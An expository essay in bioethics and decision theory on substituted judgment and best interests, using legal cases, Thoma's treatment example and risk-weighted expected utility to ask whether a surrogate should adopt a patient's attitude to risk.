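# Substituted judgment and best interests: how to take risks on another person's behalf

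## The two standards and the parts of a risky decision

Substituted judgment and best interests are the two main standards in law and medical ethics for making a decision on another person's behalf. Both apply when that person lacks capacity, meaning the ability to make that particular decision at the time. The surrogate, who decides instead, is usually a relative, a court-appointed guardian, or an attorney whom the person chose in advance. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate chooses what the person would have chosen, while under best interests, the surrogate chooses what is good for the person.

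Capacity is specific to each decision. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that someone may be unable to follow a complicated medical choice but still able to decide everyday matters. Some people prepare for losing capacity by writing an advance directive, a set of instructions for when they can no longer decide. The simplest kind only names a surrogate. A living will goes further and states what the surrogate should do. In the encyclopedia's examples, one person refuses life-prolonging treatment in a persistent vegetative state, while another wants doctors to continue it whatever happens. Neither instruction specifies a chance of recovery at which the answer would change.

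### What each standard asks, and which comes first

In substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the present circumstances if he or she still had capacity, using earlier statements as evidence. Hospital staff still work this way. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) reports that most clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on hard cases, have at some point asked what the patient would say if they could talk to the patient right now.

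The best interests standard has traditionally been more generic than substituted judgment. Surrogates and courts have asked what a reasonable person would want, and have considered goods that nearly everyone shares, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of physical and mental abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to the fact that people mostly used the standard when they knew little about the patient. But a person's good can also depend on what that person cares about. A child who can't weigh two treatments may still love dancing, and that is a reason against a treatment that would stop her from dancing. Understood this way, best interests draws on much of the same information as substituted judgment. The two still differ, because a surrogate acting for the child's good may override one of her attachments when honoring it would destroy the other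 things she cares about.

*Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* (Whitton and Frolik, 2012) illustrates the difference with the case of Esther, a widow with considerable savings who gives large sums every year to organisations that protect endangered species. She has often told her niece Helen that she would rather do this than leave a large estate. A stroke impairs Esther's mind, and Helen becomes her guardian. Helen can continue the gifts or keep the money to pay for Esther's care at home. She has a strong reason to continue the gifts if she asks what Esther would have chosen, but she should keep the money if she asks what would benefit Esther and interprets benefit narrowly.

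Medical ethics has a usual order for such conflicts:

1. If the person left a directive that covers the case, follow it.
2. If there is no directive, work out from the person's past decisions and values what he or she would have chosen.
3. If that is impossible, because the person never had capacity or because nobody knows enough about his or her wishes, choose what serves the person's interests.

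The first two steps are based on respect for autonomy, a person's authority over his or her own life. Doctors must defer to a capable patient's decision about treatment even when they think it is a poor one. Defenders of the order argue that this authority should continue after the person loses capacity, as long as others can find out how he or she would have used it. A directive can record a decision the person made in anticipation of the present circumstances. Philosophers call this precedent autonomy. Substituted judgment extends the same respect to choices the person never made.

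The last step is based on beneficence, the duty to do the patient good. It comes last because the order ranks autonomy above welfare. With an infant there is no autonomous choice to reconstruct, so the decision has to be based on welfare alone.

The argument from autonomy is strongest for a patient who is permanently unconscious, since such a patient has no present interests that could conflict with the old wishes. Dementia is harder because the patient may still have such interests. A woman who prized her intellect may have asked doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia, and may now be happy in the garden. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) objects that the decision she would have made may be a very bad one, that she will not come back to appreciate that anyone honoured it, and that on some philosophical views she may not even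 be the same person who held the wish. Putting her past wishes ahead of her present interests therefore needs a justification, and respect for autonomy provides one only if a person's authority over her own life extends that far into the future.

The law does not put substituted judgment first everywhere, either. Whitton and Frolik examined the guardianship statutes of 52 American jurisdictions and found that 28 gave guardians no general standard. The National Guardianship Association, a professional body, puts substituted judgment first, but its standards of practice make an exception where following the person's wishes would cause substantial harm. A guardian must still work out what to do about an option that only *might* cause substantial harm, as is the case with many operations and most investments.

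### From a lunatic's estate to a hospital ventilator

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. *Falling Off The Vine* (Harmon, 1990) traces it to *Ex parte Whitbread*, an English case of 1816. The court had to decide whether it could pay an allowance to a man's relatives out of his estate. The law then classed him as a lunatic, and he had no legal duty to support them. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, accepted that the court could do for the man what he would probably have done himself.

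The idea lasted a long time in English property law. In the Court of Appeal case *G v Official Solicitor* (2006), Lord Justice Mummery said that a court making a will for a patient should do what she would fairly do for herself if she could and had a competent solicitor to advise her. This idealises the patient, since the real one might not have acted fairly or had good advice. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 takes a different approach.

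American courts applied the doctrine to medicine. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969) and *Hart v. Brown* (1972), they used it to authorise kidney transplants from donors who could not legally consent. The doctrine became famous through the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a 22-year-old woman who stopped breathing after a party. Doctors saved her life, but the lack of oxygen left her in a persistent vegetative state, and after some months her parents wanted the ventilator removed. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Karen Ann Quinlan and the Right to Die* recounts that the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled 7–0 on March 31, 1976, that the right of privacy protects a person's choice to forgo life-sustaining treatment. The encyclopedia entry *Quinlan, in Re* describes the ruling as the first major one to allow doctors to stop such treatment for a patient who cannot decide.

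The New Jersey Supreme Court's reasoning in *In Re Quinlan* is odder than its reputation suggests, because the court did not turn to best interests when it lacked good evidence of the patient's wishes, as the usual order would recommend. The judges had no doubt that Karen could have decided to stop the machine if she became lucid for a moment and understood her condition. But they found the testimony about her conversations with friends before her collapse too weak to show what she would have chosen. They allowed her guardian and family to "render their best judgment" on whether she would refuse treatment, and they defended accepting the family's answer partly on the ground that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way for themselves or for those closest to them.

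In the leading medical case, the New Jersey Supreme Court did not have enough evidence about the patient, so it relied on a belief about what most people want. That is very close to asking what a reasonable person would want, the traditional test of best interests. Five years later, in *In Re Grady*, which concerned the sterilisation of a young woman with Down's syndrome, the same court called it a "disturbing paradox" to preserve someone's freedom by letting others make a profoundly personal decision for her.

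*Quinlan* was also an unusually easy case in one respect. The ventilator could be removed only if the doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that there was no reasonable possibility of Karen's returning to a "cognitive, sapient state". Once they agreed, little uncertainty about her recovery remained, so nobody had to ask how she would have weighed, say, a one-in-ten chance of recovery against years of dependence on a machine.

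The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out the two standards systematically in *Deciding for Others* (1989). They separated the question of who should decide from the question of which principle should guide the decision, and gave directives, substituted judgment and best interests as the guiding principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1995 piece by Brock for the order of priority among these principles.

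### What goes into a risky decision

Most medical decisions involve more uncertainty than Karen Quinlan's did. An operation may cure or kill the patient, and the surrogate has to choose before anyone knows which. Decision theorists split such a choice into parts: the possible outcomes of each option, such as a full recovery or an early death; the value of each outcome to the person, including how much better one is than another; and the probability of each outcome.

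A surrogate may need to know more than what could happen, how likely it is and how much it would matter to the patient. The philosopher and decision theorist Johanna Thoma gives an example that suggests this in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). A patient has a life-threatening condition and can have one of two treatments. Neither affects the patient's quality of life, and the patient values every remaining year equally.

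- **Treatment 1:** the patient loses 2 years of life for certain.
- **Treatment 2:** the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and otherwise loses none.

The average loss is 2 years under Treatment 1 and 1.8 years (10% of 18) under Treatment 2. A risk-neutral person ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes, and so chooses Treatment 2. A risk-averse person may choose Treatment 1, because they will give up some average value to avoid the worse outcomes. Choosing Treatment 1 means losing an extra 0.2 years of life on average, a little over ten weeks, but it removes any chance of losing 18 years.

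The two people can expect the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and agree that losing 18 years is exactly nine times as bad as losing 2, but still differ in their risk attitudes. A person's risk attitude is how much weight they give to better and worse possible outcomes, beyond the value and probability of those outcomes. A small difference in risk attitude can change the choice. A risk-neutral person gives the 18-year loss a weight equal to its probability, one tenth, while anyone who gives it a weight above one ninth will prefer Treatment 1.

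Some philosophers read expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, as implying that the cautious choice, Treatment 1, is a mistake. On their reading, utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and a rational person maximises average utility, so she must choose Treatment 2. Others keep the theory but let utilities reflect caution as well as value. A person can then rationally choose Treatment 1 if her utility function makes an 18-year loss more than ten times as bad as a 2-year loss. But she values the larger loss as only nine times as bad, so her utilities no longer measure value alone. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory uses utility to measure only value and represents caution with a separate risk function.

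Thoma does not try to settle which theory is right. She relies on the intuition that both treatments are reasonable choices, though an intuition proves little. Still, it is hard to say what the cautious patient has got wrong, since she has made no error about the facts or the arithmetic. Even if she were irrational, the surrogate would still have to decide whether to honour her caution or correct it.

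Treatments affect the quality of life as well as its length, so health economists count in quality-adjusted life-years, which give a year in poor health less value than a year in good health. This measures the value of an outcome better than counting years alone, but it doesn't capture a patient's attitude to risk, because two patients can agree on the quality-adjusted years at stake and still disagree about whether to risk them.

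A risk attitude is also different from a reaction to wording. Whitton and Frolik suggest that surrogates may be more willing to prolong a patient's life when a doctor tells them that 30% of such patients recover than when the doctor tells them that 70% never regain consciousness. If every patient either recovers or never regains consciousness, the two statements describe the same odds. A surrogate whose answer depends on which statement they hear is reacting to the wording, so the answer is weak evidence of how much risk the patient would accept.

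Suppose that the patient in Thoma's example is unconscious and her brother has to decide which treatment she should receive. He knows the outcomes and their probabilities, and he knows that his sister values each year of life equally. If she were awake, she would be entitled to choose either treatment. Her brother could follow her attitude to risk, if he knows it, his own, or one that anyone choosing for another person ought to adopt.

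## What a substituted judgment reconstructs

In Thoma's example, the brother must choose for his unconscious sister between a certain loss of 2 years of life and a 10% chance of losing 18. He might decide to do what she would have done. To find out what that is, he has to imagine her able to decide, give this imagined sister some of the real one's traits, tell her the facts, and note which treatment she picks. At each step he has to settle something that the instruction to choose as she would have chosen leaves open.

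### Building the imaginary decision

Capacity comes in degrees, so the brother must specify how capable the imagined sister is. She could be just clear-headed enough to sign a consent form, or as sharp as she ever was. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, also report a logical objection about a patient who has had a stroke. If she were able to decide, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke, so she would have no reason to take medicine for one. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, a doctoral thesis in medical ethics, thinks a few clarifications can resolve this objection. The natural one is to imagine the sister deciding, with a clear head, about treatment for the condition she actually has.

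Her brother must also decide which of her traits the imagined patient keeps. Broström lists the imagined patient's level of competence, beliefs, values, commitments, emotions and mood, along with the external circumstances of the decision. Her brother has to remove her present confusion, because she couldn't decide at all with it, but he needs a reason to remove the confusion and keep, say, her pessimism. The trait that matters in a gamble may be her attitude to risk.

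Even the facts pose a problem. The brother can give her the diagnosis and the odds, but real patients often get odds wrong. Phillips and Wendler describe an unconscious patient who, while competent, regularly misjudged probabilities or favoured whichever option was worded as avoiding a harm. A literal reconstruction would repeat his mistakes, which they think would show him no respect. That seems right, but a surrogate who corrects those mistakes is working out what a better-informed version of the patient would have done, rather than what this patient would have done. The surrogate then has to decide whether the patient's caution is another mistake to correct.

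Finally, the brother has to infer a choice, and there may not be one. Broström and his colleagues Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen discuss a man who was mildly depressed for most of his life. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* quotes their conclusion about how he would characteristically have responded: "Indecisiveness, rather than a definite choice, would be the result."

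### One patient, several answers

The usual formula specifies only that the imagined patient is competent. In a 2007 article that forms part of the thesis, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen drew the general conclusion that "what would the patient have decided?" has no single answer until someone specifies the imagined patient's other characteristics. This differs from the common complaint that surrogates lack evidence. A brother who knew everything his sister had ever thought would still have to decide which version of her to consult.

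Suppose that she lived with severe anxiety for thirty years and refused anything that carried a small chance of disaster. Three years ago treatment removed the anxiety, and she has been much readier to take chances since. While anxious, she would have given the 10% chance of losing 18 years a weight of 15%. The gamble would then have counted as a loss of 2.7 years, and she would have preferred to lose 2 for certain. After her recovery she gives the chance its actual weight of 10%, so the gamble counts as a loss of 1.8 years and she takes it. The options that Broström and his colleagues consider lead to different treatments:

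| The brother imagines his sister deciding | What she is like then | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| as she was when last able to decide | calm, three years into her recovery | the gamble |
| at the height of her powers | in her forties, at her sharpest and still anxious | the certain loss |
| as she characteristically decided | anxious, as for most of her adult life | the certain loss |
| under ideal conditions | calm, if anxiety counts as a defect | the gamble |
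| under conditions that are recent, favourable and characteristic enough | a blend of her past selves | depends on the blend |

Each row has a drawback. Many patients lose capacity slowly, so their last competent moment may be among their worst. A judgment from any other single moment depends partly on passing moods and circumstances. An ideal or blended sister never existed, and *A Mixed Judgment Standard* asks how obeying an imaginary agent could preserve the autonomy of a real one. Even if the brother settles on the calm sister, he has little evidence of what she would choose, because nearly all the decisions he remembers come from the anxious years.

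Perhaps the recovered sister's wishes should count, but recency can't be the reason. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* describes a case in which the anxiety came later. Phil, a retired philosopher, lived for rational inquiry and for his family. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and then a stroke left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have wanted the respirator removed. The anxious Phil would have found that decision too daunting, so the treatment would have continued. A rule that favours the latest version of a person would follow the sister after her recovery, but it would also follow Phil in his anxiety. If we want to set the anxiety aside in both cases, we have to judge which of a person's traits deserve authority, and we can't settle that by working out what either of them would have done.

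### Why a choice nobody made should bind anyone

The stipulations might follow from the reason for consulting the imagined patient, which is usually respect for autonomy. Broström and Johansson question that justification in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* (2007). They review the usual reasons for respecting people's actual choices: making choices develops the ability to choose, people feel good about running their own lives, free choice may be valuable in itself, people are responsible for what they choose, and they are often the best judges of their own interests.

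Broström and Johansson argue that these reasons either don't apply to a purely hypothetical choice or need a separate argument to show that they do. For example, an unconscious woman gets no practice at deciding and takes no responsibility for the result. The reason that seems the most likely to apply is that she knows her own interests. But if that is why her imagined choice matters, it is only evidence of what is good for her, and a surrogate acting on her best interests would want that evidence too.

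They suggest that a surrogate who tries to see the matter as the patient would is expressing respect for her. On this view, some ways of filling in the scenario are disrespectful and so ruled out, but the surrogate doesn't need to find a uniquely correct one, and a sincere mistake does the patient no harm. This makes sense of why families keep asking what the patient would choose. It is less helpful to a brother choosing between two treatments when he could respectfully arrive at either.

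Alexia Torke, Caleb Alexander and John Lantos are more willing to abandon the standard. In *Substituted Judgment*, they conclude from the empirical evidence that its moral basis is unsound. They suggest instead either setting limits by a best interests standard based on community norms or using narrative techniques that attend to the patient's dignity and individuality.

Broström replies that evidence of surrogates predicting badly doesn't show that substituted judgment is the wrong standard, because a standard can measure whether a decision was right without being a good tool for reaching it. He and Johansson also doubt that the prediction studies test substituted judgment. Those studies compare a surrogate's guess with what the patient says in an interview. Broström and Johansson think the better comparison is with what the patient would decide if fully informed, after careful thought and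 free of undue influence. If they are right, the studies can't show whether surrogates judge accurately.

### Predicting the choice or continuing the life

One response is to forecast the patient's choice. A preference predictor, a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose, can be built without a theory of the patient's true self. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses an incapacitated patient at the end of life who has no surrogate, and identifies three connected problems. Designers must restrict the inputs, they must weigh the inputs against one another, and more than one reasonable model may solve both problems. In the sister's case, a model that draws on her whole adult life could predict that she would choose the certain loss, while one that draws on the last three years predicts that she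 would choose the gamble. Both might be excellent forecasts of the sister they describe, but the designers still have to stipulate which sister to describe when they choose the data.

Phillips and Wendler propose an "endorsed life" approach, in which the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people, instead of asking what she would have chosen. Her likely choice is still a useful rule of thumb because people usually choose in line with their values, but it isn't useful when they don't.

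Their central example is a woman who always avoided injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she believed on religious grounds that invasive procedures violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong moral reason to refuse. If she had a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless but could not overcome, her past refusals give no reason to withhold the drugs. The same test applies to caution. If the sister regarded her anxiety as an illness that had narrowed her life, her brother can disregard the choices it produced. If she was glad to have always been careful, he should give weight to her carefulness, whatever first caused it.

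This seems to me the most useful of the repairs for a patient like her, because the surrogate looks for something she might really have said or shown. It also copes with mistakes about probability, because hardly anyone endorses them. But many people never form a view about their own risk attitude. Some do, and Phillips and Wendler mention a patient who valued fighting on even when the burdens were heavy and the chance of success low. Even that patient probably never said how low a chance they would accept. Where the endorsed life fits several options equally well, Phillips and Wendler accept that there is no single correct decision, which they think may come as a relief to surrogates. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser was less impressed by the proposal's novelty. In *Substituted judgment in real life* (2015), she calls it the latest in a series of attempts to find an adequate theory for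 the standard.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard* objects that the endorsed life gives no guidance when the patient's values compete. It proposes that the surrogate instead ask, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" The surrogate does the deliberating, but from the patient's values. This works well for Phil's daughter, who imagines caring about inquiry and family as he did and decides to stop the respirator.

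Things are less clear when the options are gambles. In Thoma's example, brother and sister already agree on the value of every outcome, so using her valuations instead of his changes nothing. His choice then depends on whether her attitude to risk is one of her values or part of how she decides. If it is part of how she decides, the brother uses his own attitude under the mixed standard, so a timid brother will make a timid choice for a bold sister. In the paper, a desire counts as a value only if it is strong, lasting, irreplaceable and for something wanted for its own sake, and if it helps justify the person's plans. A mountaineer's love of danger might qualify, but a slight tendency to overweight bad outcomes probably wouldn't.

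### How much the reconstructed answer should count

In his 2025 article *Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake*, the philosopher Daniel Brudney accepts that surrogates can sometimes say what the patient would choose, and asks how much the answer should matter. Moore and colleagues, introducing the article in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, describe two cases from it. One patient has been a devout Jehovah's Witness for many years. The other converted recently, isn't particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. On the usual reading of substituted judgment, the two refusals have equal authority, but Brudney thinks they shouldn't.

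He grades patients on four "axes of authenticity":

- how well the person's values hold together over time
- how well they hold together at any one time
- how far the person affirmed them on reflection
- how committed the person was to them and to the projects built on them

The answer to "what would she choose?" comes close to settling the matter for someone who scores high on all four, but it may carry little weight for someone who scores low, so that other considerations decide. The anxious sister would presumably score low on consistency over time. On Brudney's account, her brother may not need to settle which version of her is the real one, because neither version's choice would have the authority of the devout Witness's refusal.

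Brudney's earlier view, from 2009, was that substituted judgment preserves the coherence of the life a patient has led. Phillips and Wendler raise an objection that still seems important. They describe a man who loved his family but, under the stress of medical decisions, grew angry and ignored their interests. He regretted it every time and apologised. Continuing the life he led would mean ignoring his family once more. The third of Brudney's axes partly answers this objection, since the man never affirmed his outbursts.

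Most commentators who published responses to the 2025 article are reluctant to give up substituted judgment, even when they share Brudney's doubts. Moore and colleagues find that some insist even more strongly on working out what the patient would have wanted and doing it. Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder object that claims about what a patient would have wanted involve false accuracy and false certainty. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten point out that a surrogate who has learned the patient's values may still not know what to do with them. The editors judge that only Lantos fully confronts the "irreducible uncertainty" that Brudney finds in many bedside decisions and that better conversations about values would not remove.

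Even the clear case became more complicated on September 18, 2026, when the Jehovah's Witnesses changed their policy on donated blood. Members may now accept plasma, platelets, and red and white blood cells. The Jamaica Observer's *Jehovah’s Witnesses ease blood policy but maintain ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026) reports that each member decides according to conscience. The organisation's announcement, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, leaves the position on whole blood unchanged.

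A surrogate might have to decide for a lifelong Witness who lost consciousness that August, left no written directive, and now needs red cells. She may score as high as anyone on Brudney's four axes, but the surrogate still has to decide whether to imagine her knowing about the new policy. If she thought accepting red cells was wrong in itself, the announcement makes no difference. If she refused them out of loyalty to her religion's teaching, she no longer has that reason, and the policy leaves the decision to her conscience, which she can't consult while unconscious.

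### Choosing for oneself and being chosen for

Patients may have views about how someone else should choose for them, and these can differ from what they would choose for themselves. Phillips and Wendler give the case of a patient who would have had his own ventilator turned off. He might still prefer his surrogate to leave it running if giving the order would burden her with enormous guilt. His opinion of the ventilator is the same in both situations, but in the second someone else would have to give the order.

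*Proxy consent to clinical research participation* finds a related distinction in Brudney's earlier work between what a person would want done and what she would hypothetically choose at a particular moment. The difference is easy to see when the choice involves risk. The sister might be willing to take a 10% chance of losing 18 years if the decision were hers, since she would be gambling with her own life. She might not want her brother to take that chance for her, because he would have to live with the result if it went badly. Or she might want him to follow her wishes exactly, to depart from them if the facts turned out to be unusual, or to do whatever he thought best without agonising over it.

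If she would have given him that last kind of freedom, she did not want him to copy her risk attitude exactly. A defender of substituted judgment can accommodate this by letting the imagined sister choose "leave it to my brother", but that adds another stipulation, about which options to give her. A surrogate can therefore know which treatment a patient preferred and still not know how closely to follow that preference. He can't learn this from her past treatment choices, so it is worth asking people, while they can still answer, both which treatment they prefer and how closely a surrogate should follow that preference.

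### A bold person who has become fearful

Sometimes a surrogate reconstructs the wishes of a patient who is awake and now wants something different. For example, a former mountaineer chose the riskier operation whenever doctors offered her one. She now has dementia, and unfamiliar rooms and strangers frighten her. Heart surgery would probably give her several better years, but she might die during the operation. She would once have agreed immediately, but now she wants to be left alone.

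Phillips and Wendler point out that people can change their values, and that respecting a 60-year-old doesn't mean holding her to what she valued at 30. If the mountaineer came to prefer safety while she was still competent, her surrogate should disregard her earlier boldness. But they exclude from their discussion patients who, like her, object to treatment after losing capacity.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for the earlier self in 1993. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, he distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether the things one values come about. If someone once wished to play with dolls but would no longer enjoy them, the old wish gives nobody a reason to supply them. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his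 sake even after his death. Dworkin held that a person's critical interests likewise remain hers after dementia has made her unable to understand them, and that they outrank her present wishes because she formed them while she was autonomous.

Dworkin thought the earlier self should have authority only once the person can no longer act from character or conviction at all. Losing the capacity for one medical decision is not enough. If the mountaineer still acts from character or conviction in everyday life, Dworkin's argument doesn't yet apply to her.

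Dresser argued in 1986 that surrogates should give priority to the patient's present interests, because their decisions can affect only how her life goes from now on. If some of the patient's earlier interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate, but serving them now helps nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Dresser with a more radical argument. If a person's identity depends on psychological continuity, severe dementia may leave a numerically different individual, over whom the earlier one has no authority. Phillips and Wendler answer that illness very rarely destroys one person while leaving enough mental function for another to emerge, so the argument from identity applies to few patients, though Dresser's first argument doesn't depend on it.

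The example of the sailor's boat is a good reply to Dresser's argument about time, but it's unclear how far it helps with risk. The mountaineer may have thought that a life governed by fear was beneath her, and that looks like a critical interest. Another patient may simply have been willing to gamble for a slightly better average outcome. It is hard to see what we would be preserving for her sake if we kept taking such gambles after she had stopped wanting them.

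Other philosophers give more standing to patients who have lost some abilities and kept others. Agnieszka Jaworska bases this standing on whether the patient can still value things, even if she is too confused to act on her values without help. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have lost her commitment to independence but still care deeply about her family, and Jaworska would let that concern guide the surrogate. Seana Shiffrin requires less of the patient, since she thinks the exercise of a person's will deserves protection as long as the person has one. The mountaineer's refusal therefore counts now on Shiffrin's view, while on Jaworska's it depends on whether the refusal expresses something the mountaineer values or only a passing alarm.

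Fear can enter the decision in two ways. Being frightened in a hospital is a bad experience, so it counts among the outcomes of surgery whichever self has authority. Fear can also appear as extra weight given to the chance of dying, which is an attitude to risk. A surrogate can count the fright as a harm, and reduce it with sedation or a familiar person at the bedside, before deciding whose attitude to risk should prevail.

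## Whether a surrogate should copy the person's risk attitude

Suppose the brother knows how his sister values each outcome, what the odds are, and exactly how cautious she is. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* concentrates on cases like this because they still leave open whether he should use her caution when he chooses for her. Most people would agree that he should go by her view of how bad it is to lose two years of life, but it is less obvious that he has to be as wary of gambles as she is.

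### Caution as a formula

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is a good place to start, because it keeps a person's caution separate from what she values. To score an option, rank its possible outcomes from worst to best. Begin with the value of the worst one, since the person is sure to do at least that well. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

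$$\text{REU} = u(o_1) + r(p_2)\,[u(o_2)-u(o_1)] + \dots + r(p_n)\,[u(o_n)-u(o_{n-1})]$$

Here u(o₁) is the value of the worst outcome, u(oₙ) the value of the best, and p₂ the probability of getting the second-worst outcome or something better. The risk function r turns these probabilities into weights. It never gives a higher probability a lower weight, and it gives a probability of 0 a weight of 0 and a probability of 1 a weight of 1 (Mogensen 2022, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility and the person is risk-neutral. If r(p) = p², the chance of doing better counts for less than its probability, so the worst outcomes count for more.

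Thoma's Treatment 1 scores −2 because the loss of 2 years is certain. Treatment 2 has a worst outcome of −18 and a 90% chance of an outcome 18 years better, so it scores −18 + r(0.9) × 18. The table uses risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, where a larger k means more caution.

| k | Weight on the 90% chance | Score of Treatment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (risk-seeking) | 0.949 | −0.92 | Treatment 2 |
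| 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.900 | −1.80 | Treatment 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.891 | −1.97 | Treatment 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.881 | −2.14 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0.810 | −3.42 | Treatment 1 |

The choice switches at a k of about 1.12, which is very little caution. On a coin flip, someone with that k gives the worse result about 54% of the weight, compared with 75% for someone with r(p) = p². So a brother who knows only that his sister is "a bit cautious" doesn't know which treatment she would pick.

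Expected utility theory with a curved utility function can produce the same choice. If the badness of losing x years is x raised to some power, the sister prefers the certain loss when that power exceeds about 1.05. We therefore can't tell from this one choice which theory describes her better.

The theories differ on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that Mogensen presents using a lottery of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble in which 89 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. The second is between $1 million on 11 tickets and $5 million on ten, with nothing on the rest. People typically take the certain million in the first choice and the $5 million gamble in the second. Expected utility theory can't allow both, whatever the utility function, because the two options in each choice pay the same on 89 tickets, which therefore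 can't affect the ranking, and the payoffs on the other 11 don't change between choices. Buchak's formula does allow both. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to the square root of the money in millions, the certain million beats the first gamble by 1 to 0.992, and the $5 million gamble wins the second choice by 0.022 to 0.012. Thoma doubts, for reasons she gives elsewhere, that the theory can really accommodate such preferences.

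If the sister's caution is part of her utility function, as in expected utility theory, her brother adopts it when he adopts her utilities. Buchak's theory separates her risk function from her utilities, so he can adopt all of her utilities and still ask whether to adopt her risk function too.

### Defer, fix one attitude, or choose freely

Thoma distinguishes three answers. On the deferential view, the brother should use his sister's risk attitude, or his best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out. On the required view, he must use the one attitude that is morally required for choices on behalf of others, whatever he or his sister is like. On the permissive view, he may use any reasonable attitude, including his own.

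The best argument for deference is respect for autonomy. The sister would have made this choice herself if she could. If her caution is reasonable, a brother who takes a gamble he knows she would refuse replaces her judgment with his own, and he can't claim to be correcting a mistake. Thoma thinks the argument is strongest for a proxy like him, and weaker for an official who sets a policy that no individual patient would have decided. Some philosophers add that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest.

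The required view is already common in practice, though it may sound like the least natural of the three. Health economists often recommend whichever option gives the highest average number of quality-adjusted life-years. This applies a risk-neutral standard to everyone, including people who are far from risk-neutral themselves.

The strongest case for a fixed attitude comes from decisions about groups. In one of Mogensen's examples, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so each scores the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. Yet total welfare would be 11 whichever way the coin landed, compared with 10 without the flip. An official who respects both risk attitudes therefore accepts a total that is certain to be lower. Anyone who thinks that only total welfare matters has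 to override them both. Others can say that a fair split is worth the lost point, but Mogensen gives a second example, with unequal payoffs, where the conflict doesn't depend on adding up welfare.

The brother has only one sister, so he never faces this conflict. The argument for a fixed attitude in his case has to treat her possible futures as separate people. Choosing Treatment 2 is then like choosing for ten future sisters, nine of whom lose nothing while the tenth loses 18 years, and fairness to the tenth supports Treatment 1. Buchak has used this idea to defend her Risk Principle, under which a surrogate uses the person's own attitude if he knows it and the most risk-averse reasonable one if he doesn't. Thoma objects that the argument also applies when the surrogate knows the person's attitude. If the tenth sister has a claim when nobody knows the patient's attitude to risk, it's unclear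 why she should lose it when her brother finds out. A defender of the required view can accept this and protect the tenth sister in every case. But then the brother would be protecting one of his sister's possible futures from a trade-off she is willing to make, even though she is the one who will live whichever future comes about.

The permissive view assumes that both treatments are reasonable. If the sister could have picked either without making a mistake, then her brother can pick either without making a mistake about what is good for her, and anyone who thinks he has less freedom than she had needs to explain why. Thoma also cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiping Wu, who found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People were more cautious for others in some settings and bolder in others. Unless the permissive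 view is right, people regularly fail in their duty when they take risks for others. This is only weak support for the view, since people may well be failing.

### Choosing more carefully for someone else

The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose more conservatively for other people than they would choose for themselves, even when their own choices would be fully informed and ideally rational. A decision-maker feels responsible for what happens to the other person and, according to Bovens, can legitimately say that they can't risk a bad outcome "on my watch".

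Many people seem to feel this way. For *Comparing GPs' risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients'* (2018), Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou interviewed a representative sample of 1,568 French general practitioners by telephone. The doctors rated their willingness to take risks in several areas of life on an 11-point scale, and they were considerably more willing to take risks with their own health than with their patients'.

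The doctors gave up nothing by making these ratings, and neither do participants in most experiments on choosing for a stranger. A participant who doesn't care about the stranger can therefore give any answer. *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026) got around this by making participants pay. They chose between keeping an amount of money and having another person receive a sum or a lottery ticket, so the amount they gave up showed how much they valued each prize for that person. The most common pattern was to be more risk averse for the other person than for oneself. The study also used the costless method, which underestimated how many participants were more cautious for others. That may help explain why earlier costless experiments disagreed, with one finding people bolder with others' money and another finding them more careful.

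This isn't enough to support Bovens's claim, which covers a surrogate who knows that the patient would take the gamble. A doctor who is careful with patients may not know how much risk they would accept. And even if surrogates do tend to override bold patients, that doesn't show that they should.

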